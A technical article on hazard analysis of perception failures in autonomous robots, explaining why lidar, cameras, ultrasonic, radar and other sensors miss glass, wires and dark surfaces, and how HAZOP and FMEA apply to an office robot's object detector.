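# Hazard analysis of perception failures in autonomous robots, and the use of diverse sensors against them

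## How robots detect obstacles and what counts as a perception failure

Autonomous robots, such as office delivery robots, campus shuttles and self-driving cars, choose their own movements and rely on sensors and software to detect what lies ahead. Sometimes they miss a solid object. A robot can drive into a glass wall, or a vehicle into a chain across a road, and technicians then find nothing broken in the machine. A perception failure is a wrong or incomplete picture of the surroundings, whether or not a part has broken. Hazard analysis here means working out before deployment how such failures could arise, which of them could hurt someone, and what to change in the design. A common change is to add a sensor that works on a different physical principle from the existing one, in the hope that it will detect what the other misses.

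### From sensor reading to movement

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. For example, suppose someone has left a chair in a corridor, three metres in front of a delivery robot.

In the sense step, the robot's laser scanner measures distances in many directions, and a handful of readings are about three metres where the empty corridor would give twenty. McDermid and colleagues call such direct measurements sensed properties. In the understand step, software derives more abstract properties from them, for example that these neighbouring readings belong to one object, half a metre wide, straight ahead. Sensed and derived properties together make up the world model, the stored description of the surroundings. The decide step uses the world model to choose a course of action.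 *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) lists four options for a robot with an object in its path: keep going at the same speed, keep going more slowly, change path, or stop and wait. In the act step, the motors carry out the choice. The robot's position changes, the sensors take new readings, and the loop runs again.

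An object detection component, which belongs to the understand step, turns sensor readings into a list of objects and their positions. In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) treat determining whether an object is in the path as part of understanding, and choosing what to do about it as part of deciding. This distinction is useful because the planning software relies entirely on the world model. If a chair in the robot's path is missing from that model, even a planner with no defects will send the robot into it.

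A robot can miss a chair because of its sensor or its detection software. If the sensor returns nothing usable, no later software can recover the object. If the readings do contain the chair, the software may still fail to detect it, perhaps because engineers trained it on examples that included few chairs of that shape. Both failures can lead to the same collision, but they may need different remedies. A sensor of another type can supply the readings that the original one lacked. It helps less when the software was at fault, unless different software processes the new readings.

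### Missed detections, false detections and harm

A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when an obstacle is present and the robot does not register it. A false detection, or false positive, is the reverse: the robot registers an obstacle that is not there. (Usage slips now and then. Osborne and colleagues, in one step of their method, write "false negatives" for cases where the system registers something absent, which most engineers would call false positives.)

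Missed detections get most of the attention because they lead so directly to collisions, but false detections can also hurt people. Osborne and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle that brakes abruptly at a roundabout for a cyclist who does not exist, causing the vehicle behind to run into it. Making a detector more sensitive to reduce missed detections often increases false ones.

Harm is injury to people, so neither error is harm in itself. A hazard comes one stage earlier. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft since replaced, defines it as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour of the system". A robot moving at full speed towards a person it has not detected is a hazard, and a broken bone that results is the harm. How severe the harm is depends on factors that the detector does not affect. Hawkins and colleagues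 judge that a building robot that hits a standing adult might cause a bruise or a cut, while the same impact could break a small child's bones. They add that a wet floor could weaken the robot's braking and so increase the collision speed.

A hazardous failure is a deviation from intended behaviour that could lead to harm. A robot that fails to detect a wall has had a hazardous failure even if it happens to turn away before reaching it. Once analysts have found a hazardous failure, they write safety requirements that state what the robot must do to control the hazard, specifically enough that someone can check it. For example, Osborne and colleagues require a delivery robot to slow to 0.25 metres per second as it approaches a blind corner.

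All of this holds only within an operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the developers commit to showing that the robot is safe. Hawkins and colleagues call this the operational domain model, and the car industry calls it the operational design domain (ODD). It serves as a list of assumptions, and the developers probably have not analysed anything they left off it.

### Broken parts and functional insufficiencies

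Hawkins and colleagues give two examples involving an autonomous passenger shuttle. In the first, the shuttle's long-range detection sensors fail, and it limits itself to a low speed so that it can take its passengers to a safe place using only short-range sensing. In the second, the cameras that measure the distance to the footpath work as designed but perform badly when strong sunlight comes in at a low angle to the road, so the shuttle may drive too close to the footpath.

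The first shuttle has a broken part, whereas the second has what engineers call a functional insufficiency, a design limit that causes unsafe behaviour even though nothing is broken. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance in the surroundings that exposes the limit. On an overcast day the insufficiency is still there but causes no harm, which is one reason ordinary testing can miss it.

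The car industry handles the two cases under separate standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that can behave hazardously without any of the faults in ISO 26262. Its first example of a cause is an inability to perceive the environment correctly. A functional insufficiency can lie in a specification that does not require the right thing, or in a component that cannot perform as specified. For a robot in a building with glass walls, the specification is insufficient if it omits the glass, and the sensor's performance is insufficient if the specification includes the glass but the sensor cannot detect it.

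ISO distinguishes functional insufficiencies, such as a badly chosen sensor, from systematic faults, the standard term for faults built into a design. It acknowledges that a reader could interpret the former as the latter, but separates them because they need different countermeasures. This seems right in practice. A self-test can detect a dead camera, but not a working camera that cannot cope with low sun, because that camera passes every internal check. Safety ratings can mislead in the same way. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module which ISO 26262 exempts from its special safety measures may still miss objects on the road and create a hazard without any hardware or software fault.

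Sources differ in how they use the words "fault" and "failure". In ISO 26262, a fault is an abnormal condition that may appear as an error (a wrong value), which may lead to a failure (the end of some intended behaviour). By those definitions, the shuttle with the sun in its cameras has no fault and so no failure. Hawkins and colleagues nonetheless call it a potentially hazardous failure, using the word more widely to mean a deviation from what the designers intended. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) instead widens "fault" to cover fog and glare as well as dead pixels. It also includes a category for combinations of sensor defects and outside conditions. For example, a laser scanner that has lost some of its power might work in clear air but fail in fog that a new one could handle.

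Both ISO standards apply to road vehicles, so neither binds the maker of an office robot. The distinction is still useful for office robots, and a working sensor's inability to detect a wall is a very clear case of functional insufficiency.

### What the sensors measure

Lidar sends out laser light and, in the most common designs, times how long each pulse takes to come back from whatever it hits. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a wall three metres away returns the pulse after about 20 billionths of a second. These measurements form a cloud of points in space, with a point only where enough light came back.

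A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from each direction. It gives far more detail than the other sensors about what an object is, but it does not measure distance, so software has to estimate distance from geometry. Possenti and colleagues note that cameras are sensitive to lighting and weather.

Depth cameras are common on indoor robots. They produce an image in which each pixel holds a distance. Some compare the views from two lenses, some project an infrared pattern and measure how surfaces distort it, and others time reflected light much as lidar does.

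Radar transmits radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz in cars, and uses the echoes to measure an object's range, direction and speed. Darkness hardly affects it, and bad weather affects it much less than it affects optical sensors. Its characteristic problem is ghost objects, which appear when echoes bounce off several surfaces on the way back.

An ultrasonic sensor emits a pulse of sound too high for people to hear and times the echo. Sound is slow, so the echo from a wall at three metres takes about 17 thousandths of a second. The sensor has a short range and senses direction only roughly.

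Lidar, cameras and depth cameras all use light, while radar uses radio waves and ultrasonic sensors use sound. When a robot needs to detect glass, the type of signal its sensors use matters more than the number of sensors, because of how a smooth pane reflects and transmits light.

Three terms describe how engineers combine sensors. Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job. Diversity is redundancy in which the parts work in different ways, so they are less likely to fail together. The idea is old in nuclear engineering, and *Diversity*, an entry in the European Nuclear Society's encyclopedia, describes using several safety devices that work on different physical or technical principles. A channel is a complete path from sensor to detection that can work without the other paths. Two lidars of the same model give redundancy without diversity, and Hawkins and colleagues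 warn that identical components have identical limitations.

### The office robot and the translucent wall

SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, comes from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York. The first issue appeared in July 2022 and version 1.1 in July 2026, with most of the changes in the verification stage. It helps developers build a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. The process has eight stages. Developers begin by defining the operating domain and identifying hazardous scenarios, then set out how the system should operate safely, derive safety requirements and produce a design. In the sixth stage, they check for hazardous failures that the design itself might have introduced. The last two stages deal with operation outside the intended domain and with verification. Developers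 repeat these stages as the design changes. SACE covers the work before deployment but not operation or maintenance.

Example 26, in the sixth stage, concerns a robot in an office building. Analysis shows that the robot's object detection component may fail to detect translucent walls under certain conditions. To mitigate this, the analysts propose adding a sensor of a different type.

The case is realistic. Osborne and colleagues, who were developing small robots to carry packages around a three-storey university building, mention an office robot's failure to detect a transparent door as a new cause of an existing hazard. An earlier example in SACE warns that an operating domain which lists only "walls" and "doors" misses a crucial attribute, because some technologies, including lidar, cannot detect translucent walls or doors. Developers should therefore record the material as well.

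Example 26 illustrates where a mitigation fits into the process, but it lacks most of the detail an engineer would need. Hawkins and colleagues do not name the sensor already on the robot or specify the "certain conditions", which are the triggering conditions that a tester would need to reproduce. Translucent material, such as frosted glass, scatters the light that passes through it, whereas clear glass mostly does not, so a sensor that detects one may miss the other. "A different type" is also vague. A depth camera is a different type of sensor from a lidar, but both need light to come back from the wall, so both could miss the same wall in the same spot.

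If the new sensor detects the wall, one channel reports an obstacle while another reports open corridor, and someone has to decide in advance which the planner should follow. If any report of an obstacle stops the robot, every false detection from the new sensor will stop it too, perhaps with a person walking close behind. Someone also has to decide how many missed walls would be acceptable, at what speed, and how much testing it would take to show that the robot stays under that number. SACE also allows developers to address the hazard by limiting how and where a system operates. The York delivery robots, for example, work in a building whose management system could enforce lower speeds in chosen areas. Since a new component can introduce hazardous failures of its own, SACE requires the developers to repeat the failure analysis with the second sensor included in the design.

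## Why sensors miss glass and other unusual obstacles

An office robot may miss a glass wall because the signal from the glass is too weak for the sensor to register, or because the sensor measured the signal but a later step, often a filter meant to remove noise, deleted or mislabelled it. In the second case, a change of settings or software may be enough to recover the signal. Engineers who add a sensor without finding out which of the two happened may feed good new readings into the same filter.

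### Lidar and glass

Painted plaster is rough at the scale of light's wavelength, so it scatters a laser pulse in all directions and some of the light returns to the lidar whatever the angle. A clean pane of glass is smooth enough to act as a weak mirror. According to *VisAGGE* (Foster, Sun and colleagues, 2013), glass transmits about 92% of the light and reflects about 8%, while dust and surface flaws scatter a very small amount to nearby angles. The reflected light leaves at the same angle on the other side of the perpendicular, so it returns to the lidar only if the beam hits the glass almost head-on.

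The 8% holds only for beams that are not too oblique. The Fresnel equations, the standard formulas for light at a boundary between two materials, give these values for an ordinary clean pane (refractive index 1.5, both faces counted, absorption ignored):

| Angle from perpendicular | Reflected | Transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8% | 92% |
| 30° | 8% | 92% |
| 45° | 9% | 91% |
| 60° | 15% | 85% |
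| 70° | 27% | 73% |
| 80° | 54% | 46% |

Measurements agree well with such calculations. *Experimental evaluation of the dependence of the optical properties* reports a standard deviation of 0.01 between measured and calculated reflectance, and finds that angle matters mainly above 40°. Santafé-Gabarda, Álvarez and colleagues measured a broad set of glazing samples at angles up to 70° and at wavelengths including those used by lidar (*Evaluation of angular dependence of spectral reflectance and transmittance of glazing systems*). A simple physical model fitted most of their results with an error below 0.01.

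A pane that reflects half the light is harder for lidar to detect than one that reflects a twelfth of it, because at 80° the reflected light continues down the corridor, away from the sensor.

The table does not apply to coated glass. Modern buildings use a lot of low-emissivity glass, which has a thin coating to keep heat in. In *GRAR*, Shao, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that this glass is highly transparent to visible light but strongly mirror-like in the near infrared, where lidars operate (typically at 905 or 1550 nanometres). A person could not tell by eye which kind of pane the robot is facing.

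Whether a lidar detects glass depends as much on what is behind the glass as on the glass itself. Many robot lidars report only one distance per pulse, and Foster and colleagues found that, to a good approximation, it is the distance of the brightest return. A wall behind a pane returns about 85% as much light as it would without the pane, because the light crosses the glass twice and keeps about 92% of its strength each time. When Foster and colleagues placed a lidar one metre from a pane with a wall one metre behind it, the lidar detected the glass only within a range of about 2° around the perpendicular, which corresponds to a strip of glass 3.5 centimetres wide. With nothing behind the pane for 20 metres, the lidar could detect the same glass over a very wide range of angles.

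The "certain conditions" of the office robot's wall might therefore be a clean, clear pane with a pale wall or cupboard close behind it, approached at a slant, which is probably the worst case for a lidar. Dust on the glass supplies some of the scattered light, so a pane that the robot detects in the evening could be harder to detect after it has been cleaned. Frosted glass should be easier to detect.

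Height also matters because only beams at the lidar's own height can meet a vertical pane head-on. In *Mapping with Reflection*, Zhao, Yang and Schwertfeger (2019) drove a robot through a building with many windows. They found the expected bright spot on floor-to-ceiling glass, but not in a classroom where the robot was too low for the windows. The spot is unreliable even on tall panes, because vibration and uneven ground can disturb it (Tibebu, Roche and colleagues, 2021, *LiDAR-Based Glass Detection for Improved Occupancy Grid Mapping*).

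### False free space and phantom objects

Most robots steer using an occupancy grid built up from many scans. The grid is a map of small square cells, each holding an estimate of how likely the cell is to be occupied. A return from a cell raises the estimate, and a beam that passes through lowers it. As Tibebu and colleagues explain, this method assumes that objects are detectable from any angle, which is not true of glass.

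Suppose the office robot drives past the pane at half a metre per second, one metre away, scanning ten times a second. Each spot on the glass is within the 2° range for about 0.07 seconds, so the lidar detects it in at most one scan. In the eight seconds the robot takes to travel from two metres before the spot to two metres past it, the lidar completes about 80 scans, and in nearly all of them beams pass through the spot and hit the wall behind. The map marks the cell as free space because dozens of readings outweigh the single detection.

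Foster and colleagues tested lidar mapping in an atrium with straight and curved glass walls. The standard method kept only 13% of the glass and also lost the polished metal doors of a lift. But when they labelled the raw readings by hand, they found most of the glass, and a changed map rule recovered 94% of it with the same lidar. So in that building, the standard method was discarding readings of glass that the lidar had captured. However, they were mapping the building in advance, and a robot meeting a pane for the first time has fewer readings to work with.

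Reflected light can also make a lidar report an object where there is none. Suppose a beam hits glass two metres away, bounces off and travels 1.5 metres to a person on the robot's side of the pane. The light returns by the same route. Because the lidar measures only travel time, it reports an object 3.5 metres away in the beam's original direction, beyond the glass. Koch (2017) describes the same phantom objects from mirrors and shiny metal.

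Phantoms are hard to filter out. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which deals with mirrors placed deliberately to deceive a lidar, notes that real and phantom points both come from genuine laser pulses, and that their coordinates do not reveal the path the pulses took. Software has to infer the mirror from other evidence, and a mistake could delete a real obstacle. Filling in missing glass can instead create a false obstacle. *GlassGuard* (2026) warns that a pane reconstructed in the wrong place blocks floor that the robot could have used.

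### Depth cameras

A stereo depth camera finds the same point in the images from its two lenses and calculates the point's distance from how far it shifts between the images. The distance equals the focal length times the gap between the lenses, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses five centimetres apart, a point two metres away shifts by 15 pixels and a point three metres away by 10.

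Clean glass has no texture to match. If a poster hangs one metre behind a pane that is two metres away, the software matches the poster, finds a shift of 10 pixels and reports three metres of clear space. Projecting an infrared pattern does not help much, because most of the pattern goes through the pane and lands on the poster. It can even make the measurement worse. *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026) compared several sensors on objects one metre away. The depth camera, an Intel RealSense D435, failed on a glass pane with its projector on or off. It detected a thin plastic film more accurately with the projector off, probably because the projected pattern led the software to match objects behind the film.

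Time-of-flight cameras, which time reflected infrared light, have much the same problem as lidar. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) describes a small bright speckle where the camera faces the glass nearly head-on, while the rest of the pane looks like empty space. The speckle gives the correct distance, but a filter that removes isolated points could easily delete it.

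Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* that a depth camera facing glass can return either invalid readings or the distance to the background. The second error is more dangerous. Invalid readings leave a hole in the depth image, and a cautious designer can make the robot slow down for it. A background reading of, for example, three metres looks like a valid measurement, so the robot gets no warning of the glass.

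It is hard to say how often this happens. Zheng and colleagues collected 917 indoor images containing glass. The raw depth was off by more than 3% on average in 316 of them. But each average covers a whole image, so the depth of a small pane could be entirely wrong even in one of the other 601, which they class as easy.

### Image detectors trained on examples

Nearly all the light a camera receives from the direction of a glass wall comes from whatever is behind the glass. The pane adds only a faint reflection of the room on the robot's side. If both rooms are equally bright, the reflection is roughly a twelfth as bright as the transmitted light. If the far room is ten times brighter, as it may be with sunlit windows, the reflection drops below one percent of the transmitted light. A detector therefore has to rely mostly on indirect cues, such as a door handle, a sticker at eye level, or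 a frame if the glass has one.

Modern detectors are neural networks that learn such cues from labelled images. In *TOPGN*, Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues (2024) ran a robot with two of these networks and found that motion blur and strong changes in light led it to collide with glass or freeze. They also report that many such networks tend to classify other reflective surfaces as glass. Shao and colleagues found specialised glass networks unreliable on large panoramic images of city buildings. Such scenes are very different from an office corridor, but the result shows how poorly these networks can perform on new kinds of images.

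Robots can also miss obstacles that their cameras record clearly. A typical detector can identify only the classes in its training data, such as people, chairs and doors. It scores each candidate region for each class and drops the regions that score too low. The software may therefore discard a stepladder on its side, or a person in a large carnival costume, even when the image is sharp, because neither matches any class well enough. A lidar could help, provided that the robot stops for any solid cluster of points, even one it cannot classify.

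### Ultrasonic sensors

Ultrasonic sensors can detect glass because it is so much denser and stiffer than air that it reflects almost all sound, and its transparency to light makes no difference. Velmurugan and colleagues flew a small drone with two ultrasonic sensors among walls of clear plastic film less than 0.02 millimetres thick, and it avoided collisions in 17 of 22 flights. In the comparison at one metre, the ultrasonic sensor detected every object tested, including glass, in every condition.

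Ultrasonic sensors can miss surfaces that are at an angle to them. One such sensor works at 53 kilohertz, where sound has a wavelength of about 6.5 millimetres. A surface reflects sound like a mirror when its bumps are much smaller than the wavelength, as they are on plaster, cardboard and painted wood. Most surfaces in an office therefore act as mirrors for ultrasound, and a slanted wall reflects the pulse away from the sensor, just as glass does with a laser beam. Velmurugan and colleagues found that boxes return strong echoes only over a limited range of angles, and their drone hit boxes more often when it faced an edge or corner. Hopkins and colleagues found that their single ultrasonic sensor became less reliable as the glass turned away from it.

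Soft materials such as curtains, upholstery and thick clothing absorb much of the sound an ultrasonic sensor emits, so a sensor meant to protect people may miss someone wearing a thick coat.

Resolution is also coarse. From a metre away, a sensor with a 57° cone covers more than a metre of corridor, and a single echo is not enough to locate the object within that width, so the robot may stop for a door frame it could have passed. Range is short because the echo fades quickly. In the drone tests, moving an obstacle from half a metre to two metres away cut the signal by 17 decibels, a factor of about 50 in power. Propeller noise also made the echo harder to detect, so a quiet wheeled robot in an office would probably have a longer range than the published figures.

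### Radar, thermal and polarisation cameras

Car radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres. In the tests by Velmurugan and colleagues, it detected a three-millimetre glass pane and worked in fog, artificial snow and darkness, but missed the plastic film. The film is about 200 times thinner than the wavelength, and plastic reflects radio waves poorly. A smooth pane or metal panel reflects radar like a mirror, so radar can still miss it at an angle, and multiple bounces can still produce ghost objects.

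Many car radars have also discarded useful signals by design. They measure speed well but height poorly, so a stopped car and an overhead sign can produce similar echoes. To avoid braking for every sign, designers have often made the software ignore stationary objects at higher speeds. The software then ignores stationary obstacles in the car's path too, even though the radar received their echoes.

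Thermal cameras detect heat radiation from objects, at wavelengths about ten times longer than those of lidar. Weerakoon and colleagues note that transparent objects block this radiation but let visible light through. The camera therefore registers the surface of a glass pane rather than the room behind it. This helps reveal the pane only if its temperature differs from that of its surroundings. An interior partition at the same temperature as the wall next to it gives very little contrast, though a person usually stands out well.

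A polarisation camera uses the fact that light waves vibrate in different directions. Light from a lamp vibrates in all directions, but after bouncing off a smooth surface at a slant it vibrates mostly in one. Yamaguchi, Higuchi and colleagues, in *Glass Detection Using Polarization Camera and LRF for SLAM in Environment*, measured this with a camera that has tiny polarising filters over its pixels in four orientations. They fitted a curve to the four brightness values and calculated the degree of polarisation:

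D = (I_max − I_min) / (I_max + I_min)

I_max and I_min are the highest and lowest brightness as the filter direction varies. D is zero for unpolarised light and one for fully polarised light. Anything with D above 0.45 was labelled as glass.

The method fails when the camera faces the glass too directly, because the reflection is then too weakly polarised. For the reflected light alone, the Fresnel equations give a degree of polarisation, D, of 0 head-on, about 0.4 at 30°, 0.5 at 35° and nearly 1 between 55° and 60°. Consistent with this, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the camera detected glass above about 35° but missed panes at smaller angles. Their laser scanner covered angles below about 25°, which left a gap of about 10° between the two sensors. Bright light from behind the pane should lower D further, since it dilutes the polarised reflection.

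### Wires, black surfaces, overhangs and smoke

A chain across a road can be as hard to detect as glass because it is thin, even though it is opaque and often metallic. The lidar that Tibebu and colleagues used has 16 lasers spread over 30° vertically, about 2° apart. Ten metres away, neighbouring beams are 35 centimetres apart in height, so a horizontal chain can hang between two of them without either beam hitting it. At five turns a second, the same lidar takes a reading every 1.7 centimetres horizontally at that distance, so it would be unlikely to miss a vertical pole of the same thickness.

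Cameras can resolve thin objects, but the processing that follows can miss them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, explain that stereo matching easily misses wires, which cover few pixels in front of a cluttered background. Horizontal wires are harder to detect with two lenses side by side, because a wire looks the same along its length and the software cannot match points on it between the two images. Ultrasonic sensors get only a weak echo from thin objects. The study's drone detected thin poles from less than 40 centimetres away, which at two metres per second leaves less than a fifth of a second to react.

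Matte black surfaces absorb most of the light that hits them. The light a lidar receives is roughly proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. A black panel that reflects 5% of the light therefore returns a sixteenth as much as a white wall that reflects 80%, and the lidar can detect it only to a quarter of the distance. Velmurugan and colleagues found that their lidar failed completely on a black sheet one metre away. It was a small, low-power unit, and a larger one would likely detect the sheet at that distance, though perhaps not at 50 metres. Their depth camera detected the sheet, which surprised them, and they suggest that well-tuned software filled in the gaps.

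Robots often miss overhanging objects because their sensors don't point at them. Many indoor robots carry a lidar that scans a single horizontal plane, perhaps 20 centimetres above the floor, so it passes under a table top and detects only the legs. A lidar with a 30° vertical view mounted 90 centimetres up does better at a distance, but once the robot is within about 2.2 metres of an object, any part more than 60 centimetres above or below the lidar is out of view. The robot can therefore detect an object as it approaches, lose sight of it at close range, and hit it unless it remembers where the object was.

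Smoke and fog weaken a sensor's light beam on its way out and back, and they scatter some of the light back to the sensor, which can mistake it for a nearby surface. In artificial fog, Velmurugan and colleagues found that their lidar became less accurate and their depth camera became useless, while the fog had no measurable effect on their ultrasonic sensor. Filtering out faint, scattered returns can stop a robot braking for smoke, but it may also remove the returns from a person standing in the smoke. Long-wave infrared generally passes through smoke better than visible light does, which is why fire crews carry thermal cameras. Thick fog blocks more of the infrared than smoke does because its droplets are larger than smoke particles.

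### Telling a lost signal from a discarded one

Readings can be lost at several points between the detector and the planner, starting inside the sensor. The lidar that Zhao and colleagues used ignores any return below a minimum intensity, so the robot maker can't use those returns even though the detector received some light. Lowering the minimum would let the lidar detect some of the glass it misses, but would also add noise.

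The sensor then reports only some of the returns it detects. The lidar in the tests by Zhao and colleagues could report two per pulse, the strongest and the last. In one case they describe, the first return comes from the glass pane, the second and strongest from a reflection of something on the robot's side, and the last from the wall behind the glass. The sensor drops the pane's return, although the pane is the only one of the three the robot could hit by driving straight ahead. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans through Plane Optimization* describes a lidar that keeps the first and last returns instead, which would normally include the pane because it is nearest. An engineer could therefore fix this particular missed detection by choosing a different lidar, without adding a new type of sensor.

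The noise filters come next. Zhou and colleagues include an optional step that deletes small isolated groups of obstacle pixels because noise looks like that, but a short visible stretch of wire does too. Their method limits the damage by skipping this step when very few or very many pixels are labeled as obstacles, but a general-purpose filter may have no such exception.

Engineers can check whether a sensor detects an obstacle at all by recording the raw readings and looking for the obstacle in them by hand, as Foster and colleagues did with their atrium. If the obstacle appears in the readings, the engineers should check the settings and software first. If it is absent at every angle and distance that matters, they need a sensor that uses a different kind of signal.

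In the table, "good" means the sensor usually detects the obstacle within its working range, "weak" means detection depends heavily on angle, distance or light, and "blind" means the sensor usually fails to detect it. Time-of-flight cameras behave much like lidar. The table has no columns for overhanging objects or objects absent from training data, because detecting them depends more on mounting and software than on the type of sensor.

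| Sensor | Clear glass | Thin wire or chain | Matte black | Mirror or polished metal | Fog or smoke | Sources for contested ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | weak, best head-on | weak | weak | weak, best head-on | weak | Glass: Foster and colleagues; black and fog: Velmurugan and colleagues, whose small lidar failed on both glass and black |
| Stereo or pattern depth camera | blind | weak | good | blind | blind | Glass: Zheng and colleagues; black and fog: Velmurugan and colleagues |
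| Camera with trained detector | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | Glass: Weerakoon and colleagues; wire: Zhou and colleagues |
| Ultrasonic | good, weaker at a slant | weak | good | good, weaker at a slant | good | Slanted glass: Hopkins and colleagues; the rest: Velmurugan and colleagues |
| Radar | good, but blind to thin film | weak | good | good, weaker at a slant | good | Glass, film, black and fog: Velmurugan and colleagues; wire: Zhou and colleagues |
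| Thermal camera | weak | weak | weak | weak | good in smoke, weak in fog | Glass: Weerakoon and colleagues |
| Polarisation camera | good above 35°, blind head-on | weak | weak | weak | weak | Glass: Yamaguchi and colleagues |

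## Analysing how an object detection component can fail

A table of what each sensor tends to miss covers only obstacles that someone has already tested. To look for others, safety engineers analyse the object detection component itself. They ask how its output could be wrong, what would make it wrong, and what the robot would do next. Most use methods from older branches of engineering. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) needs only a description of what the component should report, while failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) needs details of the actual parts. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its causes. Hawkins and colleagues recommend HAZOP while the design is still abstract, then FMEA, perhaps with a fault tree, once developers have chosen components and know their properties.

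### HAZOP on the detector's output

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP to study the flow of liquids and gases through pipes. They take a property such as pressure, apply a guideword such as "more" or "less" to it, and ask what the combination would mean, what could cause it and what would follow. Analysts can apply the same method to the flow of information from a robot's detector, which outputs a list of objects and their positions.

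Hawkins and colleagues give five standard guidewords for a perception component and suggest two more for autonomous systems, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". Applied to the office robot, they produce a table like this:

| Guideword | What the detector reports | Example in the office | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More objects than there are | One chair appears as two | Usually none, but the robot may stop sharply in front of someone walking behind it |
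| Less | Fewer objects than there are | The glass wall is missing from the list | The robot hits the glass, which may break near someone |
| As well as | An extra area as free to drive on | The floor behind the glass counts as corridor | The planner chooses a route through the pane |
| Part of | Only part of an object | A table appears as four legs with no top | A tall robot pushes the table into someone sitting at it |
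| Other than | The wrong class of object | A person standing still appears as a coat stand | The robot passes too close and does not allow for the person moving |
| Intermittent | An object in some scans but not others | The pane appears only when the lidar faces it head-on | The robot slows down, then speeds up again towards the glass |
| Erroneous but credible | A false value that looks normal | Three metres of clear space, with glass at two metres | The robot keeps up a speed suited to an open corridor |

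The glass wall appears in four of the seven rows, and each row suggests a different safety requirement. "Less" leads to a requirement to detect the wall at all. "As well as" suggests that the robot should treat floor as free only when it has positive evidence, not just because it has detected nothing there. "Intermittent" suggests that once the robot has detected a pane, it should keep the pane in its world model for some time, even if later scans miss it. "Erroneous but credible" is the hardest to deal with, because only a separate measurement can contradict a plausible distance.

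The seven guidewords do not include "late", although timing matters for a moving robot. Suppose the robot travels at one metre per second and brakes at half a metre per second squared. It needs one metre to stop, so if it correctly detects the glass only from 80 centimetres away, it will still collide with it. Hawkins and colleagues offer their list as examples, so analysts can add a row for late detection.

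Analysts then decide which deviations could cause harm, which they cannot do from the detector's output alone. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) uses the term "hazardous internal system state" for a world model that differs significantly from reality. Small differences are unavoidable because sensors have limited resolution and processing takes time. In one of the paper's examples, a Tesla's software registered a cloud formation as a crossing truck. Molloy and McDermid consider this unlikely to be hazardous because the false truck disappears as the car drives on. In another, a Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light, which could make the car slow down when drivers behind it have no reason to expect it.

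Analysts can use HAZOP early because it does not depend on knowing the sensor, but for the same reason it cannot establish whether a deviation will happen. They can write "glass wall missing from the list" before anyone has bought a lidar, but they cannot yet say at which angles or in front of which backgrounds the lidar will fail to detect the wall.

### FMEA on the chosen sensor

FMEA works upwards from the parts, and NASA notes that it requires a fairly detailed design. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) divides the analysis into four stages. Analysts list the ways each part can fail, confirm the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by risk, and act on the worst.

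Suppose the office robot's developers have now chosen a lidar that reports the strongest and the last return from each pulse. Part of their FMEA might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Can the robot notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner motor | Stops turning | Worn bearing | No new readings | Yes, at once |
| Lidar window | Weak returns on one side | Dirt | Misses dark objects on that side | Sometimes, from a drop in signal strength |
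| Laser and receiver | No measurable return from a pane | Clean glass at a slant | Misses the wall | No |
| Return selection | Drops the pane's return | Two other returns take both places | Misses the wall | No |
| Noise filter | Deletes the few points on the pane | The points look like noise | Misses the wall | Only if it also checks the raw readings |

The HAZOP row "less" splits into three failure modes. One can be addressed with a different type of sensor, another with a lidar that keeps the first return, and the third with better filter settings.

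Many teams rank failures by scoring severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection (noticing the failure, not the obstacle) from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. With invented scores, a stopped motor might get 7 × 2 × 1 = 14, and a glass pane with no measurable return 7 × 6 × 10 = 420. The gap is reasonable because a robot can halt when it notices that its motor has stopped, but gets no warning when it misses glass. However, the scores are rough rankings and their product can mislead. A failure scored 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection gets 40, the same as one scored 2, 2 and 10, though the first could kill someone and the second is a nuisance. Teams should therefore look at severity on its own before comparing products.

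Occurrence is especially hard to score for glass. In *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment* (2024), Brosque and Halder describe how their company, SafeAI, uses FMEA on driverless haul trucks. SafeAI takes the failure modes of sensors from supplier information and rates occurrence by the number of failures per day, month or year. This works for motors and power supplies. If a truck's computer could lose power, for example, the resulting requirement is for the truck to detect the loss and stop immediately. But a lidar supplier does not know how many clean panes a robot will pass in a given building, or how often someone polishes them, so the developers have to survey the building to find out.

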